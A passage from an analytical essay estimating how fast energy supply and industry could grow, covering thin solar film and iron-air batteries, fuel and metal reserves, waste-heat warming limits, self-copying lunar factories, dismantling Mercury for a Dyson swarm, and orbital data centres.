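| 1,000 km, no storage | 19 days | 23 days |
| 1,000 km, with storage | 13 days | 16 days |

These figures assume that each factory stands next to its suppliers. Otherwise, loading, transport and storage add delays, usually two or three times between the mine and the finished solar field. Even if each delay lasted twelve days, energy supply in all four designs could double within about a month. Roughly extending the calculation to 30-day delays gives a doubling time of five or six weeks for the 1,000 km design with storage. Slow logistics could therefore triple the doubling time, but it would still be far below a year.

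### How far to trust the design

Nobody has built this system. Binder developed it with the AI model Claude Opus 4.7, and he used a later version to size the factories and estimate how long they would take to build. He cautions against taking the exact numbers too seriously, but he considers a payback time of around ten days fairly robust because the energy is spread over many materials, so a mistake about one would change the total only slightly.

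He partly checked his assumptions about the factories by giving them as much equipment as today's industries use, and energy supply still doubled in 32 days. His original assumptions are therefore optimistic, but they are not the main reason for the short doubling time. The check uses the same list of materials for the solar power system, so it does not test whether the film would work.

The film needs to be light, but not quite as light as Binder hopes. If it took ten times as much energy to make, the payback time at 1,000 km would rise from 10.4 days to about 26. But if industry had to keep using today's silicon panels, the payback time would be a year or more, and the rest of the design would do little to shorten it.

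Durability is a bigger uncertainty, because perovskites degrade in moisture and manufacturers do not yet produce these two-layer cells on a large scale. But the film does not need to last a year. Replacing film that failed after three months would take only about 2% of the energy it had delivered. Film that failed after a few weeks would be a more serious problem, since robots would have to keep laying new film on the same ground. Even without replacements, doubling today's world energy supply would take at least half a million square kilometres of film, roughly the area of Spain.

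The batteries are also unproven in this role. Chiang (2022), in slides for the battery company Form Energy, presented iron-air batteries as a cost-effective way to store power for several days, but Binder's batteries would have to charge and discharge every day. Bogomolov and Ein-Eli write in *Will Iron Forge the Future of Metal-Air Batteries* that metal-air batteries lose performance between the laboratory and commercial products, partly because the metal corrodes and charging produces unwanted hydrogen.

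Binder's voltages also look optimistic. He assumes that a cell charges at 1.55 volts and discharges at 1.0, a gap of 0.55 volts. *Energy Storage Solution Enters Iron Age (Part 2)*, in Electronics For You, reports that a typical cobalt-nickel air electrode loses 0.52 volts on discharge and 0.36 on charge, or 0.88 in total. With those losses, a battery would return roughly 40% of the energy used to charge it, compared with Binder's 55%. Binder relies on better catalysts, one of which has worked in tests for only hundreds of hours. He calls its durability the biggest open assumption about the battery and estimates that simpler catalysts would lower the efficiency to about 50%.

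Batteries with an efficiency of only 40% would add less than a day to the energy payback time. The system would need more film to charge them, but film takes little energy to make. Batteries that wore out within weeks would have a larger effect, though operators might be able to replace the catalyst and keep the iron.

Epoch AI calls this kind of work exploratory engineering and points to some early successes. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did. Epoch AI admits that it picked its examples to make the point and that the failures might look much worse. It can also take decades to turn a sound design into a working machine, as it did with Tsiolkovsky's rockets, although AI engineers might do it faster.

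### Fossil fuels, fission and fusion

Binder thinks that fossil-fuel and nuclear plants, like solar power, would take only days to weeks to produce as much energy as was used to build them, if engineers pushed them to their physical limits. He leaves out wind and hydropower because they cannot supply enough energy for a much larger economy.

He sets fossil fuels aside because supplies are finite and burning them would release vast amounts of carbon dioxide long before they ran out. That is a good reason not to rely on them for many doublings, but industry may still use them for the first one or two. Companies that need power quickly are already buying gas generators. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Ontiveros, 2026) tracks 75 gigawatts of firm orders for generating power at data-centre sites. That is only about 0.4% of world energy use,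 but it suggests that builders in a hurry will not wait for better solar panels.

Fission reactors are large and take years to build. Suppose a reactor took two years to build but then needed only 20 days to generate the energy used to build it. Nuclear power could then double only about every six months. That would be far too slow for an economy that could otherwise double in weeks, but fast enough if other industries also took six months to double. Binder's case against fission is therefore weaker if machinery limits growth. He expects fusion plants to take even longer to build, and nobody has yet shown that they can work commercially.

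### A limit on one sector

The 16-day doubling time applies only to energy supply. Binder estimated the energy needed to build the solar power system and its factories, but left out the energy needed for everything else. This omission can only make growth look faster, so a whole economy must grow more slowly.

He thinks mining and smelting are unlikely to slow growth much. He is less sure about vehicles, robots and computer chips, which have long supply chains and need precise manufacturing, and he doesn't estimate how fast those industries could double. With production methods like today's, the economy would double only every five and a half months even if energy were free. With the solar design, an all-electric economy would double at close to that pace, compared with every 17 months with today's panels. Thirty doublings would then take about 14 years instead of 43, before accounting for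 lags and consumption.

Industry could double in weeks only if the rest of it improved as much as the solar panels. Even rapid progress might not achieve this while industry remains on Earth. In the earlier example, where the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before, the eighth would still take about eleven weeks, and by then solar film would cover all the land. On that path, Binder's solar power system would never limit growth. Energy is more likely to slow the first doublings, while industry still depends on silicon panels and fossil fuels and engineers are trying to make the film last.

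## How much energy use the Earth can carry

Binder's solar film would cover all of the Earth's land after about eight doublings of energy use. Growth on Earth could stop sooner if fuels or metals ran short. It could also continue beyond eight doublings with solar film on the sea or with nuclear fusion, but nearly all the energy people use becomes heat that the Earth has to radiate into space.

### Oil, gas and coal

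In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that people have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels of oil and could recover another 1,500 billion. About 500 billion barrels went into building the factories, roads and other capital that exist today. An economy four times as large would need three more sets of that capital, which would use all the remaining oil. Lorries, aircraft and chemical plants would also need oil during the build-up. Including those uses, each extra set takes 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, so oil would run out when the economy was about two and a half to three times its present size.

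Gas would last longer than oil. People have extracted only 16% of the recoverable gas, and Binder expects shortages to begin when the economy is eight to ten times larger, after about three doublings. Coal could last for many more doublings, but burning that much of it would be catastrophic for the climate. A reader who commented on *The AI Industrial Explosion* noted that companies already turn gas and coal into oil. Binder replied that his limit on oil applies only to today's production methods and that industry has plenty of substitutes.

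*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) counts about four times as much oil as Binder does. Smith works for the rocket company Blue Origin, which would gain from a move into space, but the paper's arithmetic is easy to check. Its figures for coal, oil, gas and uranium add up to about 644,000 exajoules, nine-tenths of it coal. That would last a thousand years at today's rate of use, or one year at a thousand times that rate. If energy use doubled every year, these fuels would be gone in nine and a half years.

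Fusion would remove the fuel limit, if engineers could make it work. Seawater contains deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. By Nachtrieb and Smith's figures, fusing all of it would release enough energy for 25 years at a billion times today's use.

### What costlier mining does to growth

Fuels and ores get more expensive to extract long before they run out. Binder tested this effect by raising the amount of equipment that mines and wells need per unit of output. The growth rate starts at 0.79 a year, assuming that plants run around the clock and that robots and computing are at their central cost estimates.

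| Equipment needed per unit of output | 2 times today's | 5 times | 10 times | 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate if only oil and gas get costlier | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| Growth rate if only copper, nickel, lead and zinc do | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Growth rate if all mining does | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| Doubling time if all mining does | 1.0 years | 1.4 years | 2.2 years | 4.2 years |

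Oil and gas cause most of the slowdown because they are by far the largest part of the mining industry. But abandoning them could slow growth even more. With projected 2030 costs, the economy in Binder's model grows at 0.50 a year on nuclear power and 0.45 on solar power with four hours of batteries. Both rates are below the 0.58 it reaches when oil and gas need five times as much equipment. Binder agreed with a reader that four hours of storage is not nearly enough, so the solar figure is probably too high.

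### Copper, nickel and scarcer elements

Unlike fuels, metals aren't used up when people use them. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's buildings and machines means mining about as much copper as people have mined in all of history. The average copper ore was about 2% copper in 1900 and is about 0.5% today. Binder expects 0.25% in an economy five times as large and 0.15% in one ten times as large. At 0.15%, miners would have to process 3.3 times as much rock per tonne of copper as they do now.

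At concentrations below about 0.1%, copper atoms sit inside the crystals of ordinary rock instead of forming separate mineral grains, and freeing them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Iron and aluminium have no such threshold, and a fast-growing industry would use far more steel than copper. Binder therefore expects declining ore grades to lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year over the first several doublings.

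A solar build-out also needs some rarer elements. Binder calculated how many million tonnes of each element his design would need. The last column shows today's reserves (known deposits that companies can mine profitably) divided by the amount needed per terawatt.

| Element | Needed for 100 TW | Needed for 1,000 TW | Needed for 6,000 TW | Reserves | Reserves run out at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
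| Caesium | 0.31 | 3.1 | 18 | at most 0.19 | 60 TW |
| Iodine | 9.1 | 91 | 541 | 6.3 | 70 TW |
| Tin | 1.2 | 12 | 74 | 6.0 | 480 TW |
| Nickel | 26 | 259 | 1,546 | 140 | 540 TW |
| Copper | 88 | 884 | 5,269 | 980 | 1,100 TW |
| Iron | 2,751 | 27,512 | 163,971 | 87,000 | 3,200 TW |

Caesium and iodine reserves would run out within the first two doublings. Industry could extract iodine from seawater at a higher cost, and Binder thinks engineers could design the light-absorbing layer without caesium.

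He seems too optimistic in expecting copper to run short only once film covers most of the land. Known copper resources, including deposits that are not yet profitable, come to about 1,500 million tonnes. That is enough for 1,700 TW, with film on less than a third of the land. Covering the rest would depend on deposits that geologists expect but have not found. Aluminium could replace much of the copper, since an aluminium cable weighs half as much as a copper one that carries the same current, but motors and transformers wound with aluminium would be about 1.3 times as large.

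Nickel could run short even sooner. Known resources of roughly 350 million tonnes would be enough for about 1,350 TW, and metal-rich nodules on one part of the Pacific floor hold another 270 million tonnes. Nearly all the nickel goes into the batteries, so a different battery design might avoid the problem.

All these figures are for building the system once. Each part lasts only a year, so industry would have to recover nearly all the elements from old film and batteries. Robots and factories need scarce elements too. Dysprosium, for example, keeps the magnets in electric motors working at high temperatures. To get it, miners would have to dig up 50 to 100 times as much of other rare earths.

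The reader who raised the point about gas and coal also estimated that extracting today's output of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the entire economy produces. Industry therefore probably could not keep using these metals as freely as it does now. But much of the mined gold is in jewellery and bank vaults, and electronics makers could buy it if the price rose high enough. Shortages like these would force engineers to redesign products, which takes time, but none of them would clearly stop growth before a shortage of land would.

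### Land and sea

At 40 watts per square metre, solar film over all 149 million square kilometres of the Earth's land would supply 6,000 TW, about 300 times today's energy use, or 8.2 doublings. This is an upper estimate because it assumes that all land, including Antarctica and Scotland, is as sunny as a good solar site.

It would also leave no room for farms, forests or towns. If the film covered only a fifth of the land, roughly the share that is desert or other barren ground, it would supply 60 times today's use, or 5.9 doublings. That is only 2.3 doublings fewer than if it covered all the land.

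The oceans have about 2.4 times the area of the land. At the same 40 watts per square metre, film covering both would supply about 20,000 TW, which is a thousand times today's use, or ten doublings. The film at sea would have to survive storms and salt water, and power lines from the middle of the Pacific would be far longer than the 1,000 km in Binder's main design. The film would also shade the plankton that nearly all marine life depends on.

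More efficient cells would add less than one doubling, because the theoretical maximum for this kind of two-layer cell is about 46%, compared with Binder's 25%.

### Waste heat

Fission, fusion and fossil fuels release heat that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel as stored energy. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) calculates that today's energy use releases about 0.04 watts per square metre, averaged over the whole Earth, far less than the 2.7 watts that greenhouse gases from human activity add. At a hundred times today's use, waste heat would be about 4 watts per square metre, roughly the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, and at a thousand times it would be about 40 watts.

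To turn this into a temperature, Balbi and Lingam use the fact that a warm surface radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. The Earth absorbs about 238 watts of sunlight per square metre, and its average surface temperature is 288 kelvin (15°C). If waste heat adds *Q* watts per square metre, the surface has to warm until it radiates the extra heat away:

warming = 288 × [(1 + *Q*/238)^(1/4) − 1]

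For *Q* = 4 this gives 1.2°C, and for *Q* = 40 it gives 11°C. *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth* (2020) uses a different climate model and estimates that today's waste heat causes 0.012°C of warming, which also scales to 1.2°C at a hundred times today's energy use.

Both results are probably too low. Climate scientists expect a doubling of carbon dioxide to warm the Earth by about 3°C, because warmer air holds more water vapour and melting ice exposes darker ground. Four watts of waste heat should set off much the same feedbacks. Balbi and Lingam say their formula underestimates the warming because it leaves out changes in the atmosphere.

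The paper considers three levels of dangerous warming. Rapid warming of about 6°C might be enough to make ecosystems collapse worldwide. At 12°C, large parts of the Earth could become too hot for people and most other mammals. At about 42°C, the planet could start losing its water to space. By the paper's formula, 6°C corresponds to about 520 times today's energy use, or about 200 times if feedbacks make warming two and a half times as large.

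Mullan and Haqq-Misra's *Population Growth, Energy Use* (2018) gives a similar limit of 2.2×10¹⁶ watts, or 1,100 times today's use, for 12°C of warming. Slower growth would delay reaching the limit but would not raise it. At ordinary growth rates, waste heat could add about 3°C within a few hundred years, according to *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society* (2014), which would leave plenty of time to prepare. If energy use doubled every year, the same warming would take about eight years.

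### When solar panels add heat

Solar panels mostly move heat that sunlight would have produced anyway. Bare ground turns most sunlight into heat on the spot. A panel turns some of the light into electricity, which becomes heat wherever people use it. The planet as a whole gets warmer only if the panel is darker than the ground it covers, because it then absorbs light that the ground would have reflected into space.

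Balbi and Lingam calculate that a perfect panel, which absorbs all light and converts all of it, would add about 0.3 watts of heat for each watt it supplies. Real panels add more. If 200 watts of sunlight fall on each square metre, and Binder's film reflects 5% of the light and turns 40 watts into electricity, the film absorbs 190 watts. Desert sand that reflects 30% absorbs 140 watts, so covering it with the film adds 50 watts of heat, or 1.25 watts per watt of electricity. Replacing a forest that reflects 15% adds 0.5 watts per watt of electricity, and covering dark open water adds almost nothing.

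A nuclear plant that turns 40% of its heat into electricity produces 2.5 watts of heat for each watt of electricity, so solar power still warms the Earth less. But solar power's advantage is smallest in bright deserts, the land that people would probably give up first. If the ground reflected 20% of sunlight on average, covering all the land with solar film would add about 9 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. The simple formula gives 2.6°C of warming for that, and feedbacks would perhaps double or triple it. Nuclear plants supplying the same electricity would add nearly 30 watts per square metre.

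Collecting sunlight in space and beaming the power down would still heat the Earth, because the Earth would not otherwise receive that energy. Engineers could instead block some sunlight, with particles in the upper atmosphere or sunshades in space. To cancel the heat from a thousand-fold increase in energy use, they would have to block about a sixth of the sunlight, which would also reduce the output of any solar panels below. Even if they blocked all sunlight, the Earth at its present temperature could get rid of only 6,000 times today's waste heat, which is equivalent to 12.6 doublings.

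### How many doublings fit

The table puts the limits in order. Temperatures come from Balbi and Lingam's formula, without feedbacks, except in the last row.

| Limit | Multiple of today's energy use | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Solar film on a fifth of the land | 60 | 5.9 |
| Nuclear or fossil heat equal to doubled carbon dioxide | 100 | 6.6 |
| Solar film on all land | 300 | 8.2 |
| Nuclear or fossil heat, 6°C of warming | 520 | 9.0 |
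| Solar film on land and sea | 1,000 | 10.0 |
| Nuclear or fossil heat, 12°C of warming | 1,100 | 10.1 |
| Nuclear or fossil heat, 42°C of warming | 4,400 | 12.1 |
| Surface reaches 100°C | 22,000 | 14.4 |

The last row is Nachtrieb and Smith's limit, which is too high because their model has no greenhouse effect. Even that limit allows fewer than fifteen of the thirty doublings in a billion-fold increase.

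A society that wanted to keep its farms, forests and climate would have to stop after six or seven doublings of energy use on Earth. About eight are possible if solar film replaces everything on land, and perhaps ten if industry also covers the sea or people accept warming that would make much of the planet uninhabitable. A billion-fold increase takes about 30 doublings, so 20 to 22 would have to happen in space, or as many as 24 if people keep the farms, forests and climate.

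## Moving industry into space

The Earth has room for at most about ten doublings of energy use, so the other twenty have to happen in space, where there is far more sunlight to collect and waste heat does not warm the Earth.

### The size of the finished swarm

At the Earth's distance from the Sun, a square metre facing the Sun receives about 1,361 watts. A collector that is 20% efficient turns this into 272 watts. To supply the end point of 2×10²² watts, a Dyson swarm would need

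2×10²² ÷ 272 ≈ 7×10¹⁹ square metres

of collector, or about 140,000 times the surface area of the Earth. Spread around the Sun at that distance, the collectors would block less than a thousandth of its light.

If the collectors weighed 100 grams per square metre, like Binder's solar film, they would weigh 7×10¹⁸ kg in total. That is a ten-thousandth of the Moon's mass, or a layer of rock about 65 metres deep over the whole lunar surface. Even if the factories, computers and radiators that used the power weighed a hundred times as much as the collectors, the total would be only about 1% of the Moon's mass.

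The supply of carbon is a tighter constraint than total mass. Binder's film is mostly plastic, which contains carbon, and lunar soil has only about 100 grams of carbon per tonne, according to the proceedings of a 1980 NASA summer study, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982). If the film were half carbon, industry would have to process nearly half the Moon to make it. A lunar industry would instead have to use aluminium, silicon or glass, whose ingredients are abundant in the soil, or fetch carbon from asteroids.

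### Why launch energy is not the limit

Lifting a kilogram out of the Earth's gravity takes at least 63 megajoules (MJ). A kilogram of solar film covers ten square metres and supplies about 2,700 watts in space, so it generates that much energy in about six hours. Leaving the Moon takes only 2.8 MJ per kilogram, which the film generates in 17 minutes.

Real launches waste a lot of energy, but even if a rocket used fifty times the minimum, solar film launched from Earth would generate that much energy in about two weeks. Binder expects the film to produce an average of 40 watts per square metre at a sunny site on the ground. In space it would supply nearly seven times as much and wouldn't need batteries for the night. Nobody knows whether such thin film would survive the radiation for long, but the energy needed to launch it would not hold back growth.

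### How many rockets, and how large a seed

The number of rockets is a much tighter limit. PJ Media's *Waste Not, Want Not* (2026), an opinion column, reports that SpaceX is seeking approval for up to 456 launches a year of its Starship rocket from its site in Texas. Those flights could put 46,000 tonnes a year into low orbit, at about 100 tonnes each. At that rate, launching the whole swarm from Earth would take 160 billion years. Industry therefore has to make almost everything in space, starting from a small "seed" that can copy itself.

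*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* cites a working group that imagined landing a 100-ton plant on the Moon to make a million tons of solar cells. A plant that couldn't copy itself would need 6,000 years to make that many.

The 1980 NASA study described a possible design for a self-copying plant. Its seed also weighs 100 tonnes. Robots unpack it, level the ground and lay a floor of melted rock 120 metres across. Mining robots then bring in soil, a chemical plant separates the elements, and other machines shape the materials into parts and assemble them. A canopy of solar cells supplies 1.7 megawatts, about what 6,000 square metres of collectors would supply in the finished swarm.

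The seed makes 100 tonnes of its own components in one working year. In the study's growth table, each working year takes two calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory is idle during the two-week lunar night. If each factory built its own copy, yearly output would pass a million tonnes after about 15 working years, or 30 calendar years. If all the factories worked together on one copy at a time, each new factory would start contributing sooner, and output would reach a million tonnes after ten working years.

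The 100-tonne mass and one-year copying time are weak grounds for a forecast, because the study's team chose both as trial values. The team then estimated the parts separately and found that a seed with that output might weigh 63 to 146 tonnes and need 0.5 to 11.5 megawatts. Freitas and Gilbreath say the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy is unknown.

A larger seed would shorten the wait. The table assumes 1.7 megawatts for every 100 tonnes landed.

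| Mass landed | Power at the start | Doublings needed to reach 2×10²² watts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tonnes | 1.7 megawatts | 53 |
| 10,000 tonnes | 170 megawatts | 47 |
| 1 million tonnes | 17 gigawatts | 40 |
| 100 million tonnes | 1.7 terawatts | 33 |

Space industry needs many more than twenty doublings because it starts far smaller than industry on Earth. At one doubling every two calendar years, a single 100-tonne seed would take 107 years to complete them. If the seed were launched only after industry on Earth had no room left to expand, total energy use would hardly grow for most of that time. Launching more seeds, or launching them while industry on Earth could still double several times, would shorten this period of slow growth.

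A single seed would be easy to launch. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) assumes that landing a kilogram near the lunar poles requires about four kilograms in low Earth orbit, so a 100-tonne seed would need about four Starship loads. But if a factory had to weigh a million tonnes before it could make everything it used, it would need 40,000 loads, which would take 88 years at 456 launches a year. An Earth with a hundred times today's industry could presumably launch a hundred times as many rockets and finish within a year.

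### Parts that have to come from Earth

A factory has full "closure" if it can make every part of itself. According to earlier studies that Freitas and Gilbreath cite, space factories could reach 90–96% closure by weight. The remaining "vitamin parts", such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, would come from Earth.

Full closure, where a factory makes all of its own parts, takes more machines and much more material than partial closure. At over 90% closure, a factory has to process between 2 and 14 kg of soil for each kilogram it makes. At full closure it needs at least 45 kg, and only if engineers restrict its design to 18 common elements. With the 84 elements that American industry uses, it needs nearly three tonnes, because the soil contains only traces of the rarest ones.

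Importing parts such as chips from Earth works well at first. If SpaceX flew 456 loads a year, it could deliver about 11,000 tonnes to the Moon. If imports made up 4% of each new factory, that would be enough for 285,000 tonnes of new factories a year. A single seed would reach that rate after 11 or 12 doublings. Cutting the imported share to 0.4% would allow just 3.3 more doublings, so industry in space would eventually have to make its own chips.

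### Building up in generations

Metzger and colleagues planned for this from the start. Their first shipment weighs under eight tonnes and cannot copy itself. It contains excavators, chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, 3D printers and three humanoid robots. People on Earth control the robots, despite a round-trip signal delay of about 2.5 seconds.

These machines build a cruder set, about 2.5 times as heavy, because the first lunar alloys would be poor. Each later generation makes better materials and more of its own electronics. The third makes 90% of its electronics and the fifth makes 99%, including its own chips. By the sixth, the lunar industry makes everything itself and runs almost without human control.

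The plan requires 12 to 41 tonnes of cargo. With 12 tonnes and slow production, the Moon ends up with 156 tonnes of machinery and 60 robots after about 20 years. With 41 tonnes and machines that work at full speed, it could have 40,000 tonnes of machinery and 100,000 robots.

The result depends heavily on how fast machines can make parts. The model assumes that each printer makes 0.5 kg an hour, but commercial printers made only 0.10 to 0.15 kg an hour when the paper was written. At that speed, each generation could take ten years instead of two. Metzger and colleagues expect casting to be faster than printing. If sunlight let factories run only 40% of the time instead of 70%, the resulting industry would be less than a tenth as large.

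Making electronics on the Moon is the least certain step. The percentages in the model are targets, and the model does not include a design for a chip factory. In the paper's scenario, early lunar chips would be much cruder than those from Earth, so making them would not require the most advanced lithography machines. But even older chip factories use many specialised materials and tools.

*Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) also estimates that a self-supporting space industry would take several decades to build, and it spreads the cost over that period so that governments can afford it. AI engineers backed by a fully automated economy could probably move faster. They could test many designs at once and would not have to wait for yearly budgets, though they would still have to find out how machines wear in lunar dust.

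Metzger and colleagues extrapolate the industry's growth after it can sustain itself. Their fifth generation uses 10¹⁵ joules a year. If that figure tripled every year, it would pass the energy use of the United States after 11 years and reach a billion times the world's current energy use after about 31. They don't model this expansion in detail, and tripling every year would be harder to sustain once ships had to carry materials between planets and asteroids.

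### The time cargo takes to travel

Cargo takes about three days to reach the Moon. On the lowest-energy routes, it takes about three and a half months to reach Mercury and more than 15 months to reach Ceres, the largest body in the asteroid belt. Faster routes need more fuel.

Such delays would hardly matter to an economy that doubled every twenty years. In one that doubled every six months, industry would become six times as large while cargo was on its way from Ceres. Like construction lags on Earth, these long journeys would slow growth.

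The penalty applies in full only if every new factory depends on distant supplies. A seed factory that can get all its materials at one site makes the long journey once, and its copies can be built around it. The Moon has enough rock for the swarm, but not enough of every element. Metzger and colleagues want to move the main industry to the asteroid belt early because the Moon's polar ice, its best source of hydrogen and carbon, is limited. In their plan, six ships carry 72 tonnes of machinery to Ceres, using about 1,400 tonnes of propellant made on the Moon. Signals from Earth take tens of minutes to arrive, so the machines would have to operate without human control from Earth.

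### Getting rid of heat

In a vacuum, equipment can lose heat only by radiating it. A surface at 60°C radiates about 700 watts per square metre from each side. If the finished swarm turned all of its 2×10²² watts into heat at that temperature, it would need about 1.4×10¹⁹ square metres of two-sided radiators, roughly a fifth of the collectors' area. Radiators need pipes and coolant, so they would be heavier than film. At 5 kg per square metre, they would weigh ten times as much as the collectors, but still only a thousandth as much as the Moon.

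The collectors could cool themselves by radiating heat from both sides. Film at the Earth's distance from the Sun would settle at about 40°C. At Mercury's distance it would reach about 235°C, too hot for most plastics, so collectors there would need different materials.

Heat is harder to shed when industry is packed closely together, because radiators work well only if they face empty sky. If the Moon's whole surface were at 127°C, roughly its midday temperature at the equator, it could radiate about 4×10¹⁶ watts more than it absorbs from the Sun. That is about 2,000 times the world's current energy use, or 11 doublings. Most of the industry in the later doublings would therefore have to float freely in space.

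### Taking Mercury apart

The best-known estimate of how fast a swarm could grow is by the Oxford researchers Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, wanted to know whether a civilisation could power probes to other galaxies, and they needed nearly all the Sun's light to do it. Their plan takes the planet Mercury apart and turns it into solar collectors. It makes five assumptions:

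- The collectors deliver a third of the sunlight they intercept to Mercury as useful power, after all the losses in converting and beaming it.
- The first power source is one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
- A tenth of the power throws material into space, for example with electromagnetic launchers called mass drivers. The rest goes into breaking chemical bonds and processing material, or is lost.
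- Turning the material into collectors and moving them into the right orbits takes five years.
- Half of Mercury's material is suitable for collectors, which weigh 3.92 kg per square metre.

New collectors send power back to Mercury, where it is used to lift material for more collectors. Power grows in five-year steps at first and smoothly later. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that the whole planet would be gone after 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years.

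Under these assumptions, the swarm would double in less than two days if new collectors started work immediately. At Mercury's distance, sunlight delivers about 9,200 watts per square metre. Each square metre of collector supplies a third of that, about 3,050 watts, of which 305 go into lifting material. At 9 MJ per kilogram, this lifts about 1,070 kg a year. Half of that material is usable, enough for 136 square metres of new collector.

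The five-year wait makes growth much slower. In the lag equation from the earlier discussion of construction delays, *g*·e^(5*g*) = 136 gives a growth rate of 0.99 a year, or a doubling every eight months. The table shows roughly how changing one assumption would affect the time to dismantle Mercury.

| Assumption | Doubling time | Time to take Mercury apart |
|---|---|---|
| As in the original plan | 8.4 months | 36 years |
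| Ten square kilometres of panels at the start | 8.4 months | 33 years |
| 1% of power for lifting instead of 10% | 13 months | 59 years |
| One year of processing instead of five | 2.3 months | 10 years |
| Six months of processing | 6 weeks | 6 years |

The estimate in the first row is longer than Armstrong and Sandberg's 31 years, probably because this simpler calculation ignores that lifting material gets easier as the planet shrinks. The processing time matters most. Cutting it to a tenth saves about thirty years, while starting with ten times as many panels saves just over two.

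The five-year figure is a guess that covers everything a real factory would do. Armstrong and Sandberg do not count the machines that process the material, or the time it takes to build more of them as the flow increases. In the NASA study, by contrast, the growth rate depends entirely on how fast factories copy themselves. If the factories near Mercury took a year to copy themselves, shortening the processing time to six months would help little.

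A billion-fold increase in energy use, to 2×10²² watts, would require dismantling far less than all of Mercury. By the same rough calculation, the swarm would supply that much power about four years before the planet was fully dismantled, or around year 27 on Armstrong and Sandberg's timetable.

### Would Mercury melt?

*Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* points out that the plan sends enormous amounts of power to one small planet. It calculates that if all the Sun's output became heat on Mercury, the surface would have to reach 97,000 kelvin to radiate it away. Mercury's rocks melt at about 2,000 kelvin, and the most heat-resistant known material melts at about 4,000. If the launch equipment had to stay below these melting points, dismantling the planet would take decades to millennia longer than 31 years.

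This objection is strong against dismantling all of Mercury, but much weaker against a billion-fold increase in energy use. Collecting 2×10²² watts would take only about 0.016% of the planet's mass, even with collectors weighing 3.92 kg per square metre. At 2,000 kelvin, Mercury could radiate heat fast enough for industry to process and lift that much material in about two years. If machinery failed above 1,000 kelvin, the same job would take about 35 years, or less than four if the processing happened off the planet. Lighter collectors would shorten these times. The post also suggests mining asteroids, which have weak gravity and are spread out enough to lose heat easily.

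Another criticism is that taking Mercury apart would take too much energy. Popular Science's *Why Turning Mercury Into a Dyson Sphere to Harvest Solar Energy* reports a calculation by the Forbes writer Alex Knapp, with help from the astronomer Phil Plait, that recovering the energy would take 174 years. That seems to assume a very small set of collectors. Overcoming Mercury's gravity would require 1.8×10³⁰ joules, which the Sun emits in about 80 minutes, so taking 174 years to collect that much would mean capturing less than a millionth of the Sun's output.

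The three plans for space industry agree more closely on speed than on how to achieve it.

| | NASA study of 1980 | Metzger and colleagues | Armstrong and Sandberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting equipment | 100 tonnes on the Moon | 12–41 tonnes on the Moon, in stages | 1 km² of panels on Mercury |
| Doubling time | Two calendar years, or about 17 months if factories cooperate | About eight months, once self-sufficient | About eight months |
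| Parts from Earth | Probably 4–10% at first | None by the sixth generation | None |
| What mainly sets the pace | Assumed copying time | Printing speed and machine weight | Assumed processing time |

Doubling times of eight months to two years are close to Binder's estimates for industry on Earth, but this agreement is weak evidence. The NASA team, and Armstrong and Sandberg, both assumed the number that most affects their results, and Metzger and colleagues assumed a printing speed that machines had not yet reached. None of these studies shows whether industry in space could grow as fast as industry on Earth.

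### Orbital data centres in 2026

The largest industrial plans for space in 2026 are for data centres. In late November, according to a PJ Media column, the US communications regulator approved up to a million SpaceX satellites. Each would carry 72 of Nvidia's AI processors, and launches are to begin in 2027. By the column's estimate, 456 Starship flights a year would add about three gigawatts of computing. That is about 1% of the growth in world energy use in 2025.

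The attraction of putting data centers in space is cheap power. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) explains that solar panels in the right orbit get stronger and steadier sunlight than those on the ground, and that satellites currently need fewer permits than buildings. Forethought's podcast episode about the report, *will we put data centers in space*, says the idea depends on Starship cutting launch costs to about $100 per kilogram or less. The episode also discusses why cooling may not be a major problem, which fits the modest radiator areas calculated above.

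Estimates of the cost of data centres in space vary widely. PJ Media quotes a SpaceX enthusiast who estimates that launching a one-gigawatt data centre would cost $1.3 billion, compared with $30–50 billion for its chips. The launch figure assumes 13,000 tonnes at $100 per kilogram. The Mint article *SpaceX’s $2.9 trillion value is built on AI data centers* reports that the consultancy Wood Mackenzie puts the cost of the same capacity at $170 billion, three times the cost on Earth. Launches and satellites account for about $100 billion of this.

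Wood Mackenzie thinks orbital data centres could compete if launch costs fell by 70%. Even if the whole $100 billion fell by that much, the total would still be $100 billion, compared with about $57 billion on Earth. Wood Mackenzie's comparison presumably also counts savings on electricity and other running costs. SpaceX aims to cut launch costs by 90%.

An analyst's cash-flow model in RenewEconomy's *Should we send data centres into orbit* estimates that operators would need to earn about $11.30 a year per watt of capacity but could probably earn only $8.50. The analyst, who used AI to build the model's table and gather most of the data, thinks orbital data centres could succeed only if demand kept growing extremely fast and space technology improved unusually quickly.

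Repairs and replacements could raise the cost further. In a comment on *will we really put data centers in space*, a reader objected that Forethought's report spreads the cost of hardware over the same number of years in orbit as on the ground. A company can keep using a chip on Earth for as long as it is worthwhile, but a chip in orbit can't be used after its satellite stops working. The reader also doubted that the report budgeted enough for propulsion, batteries and communication links.

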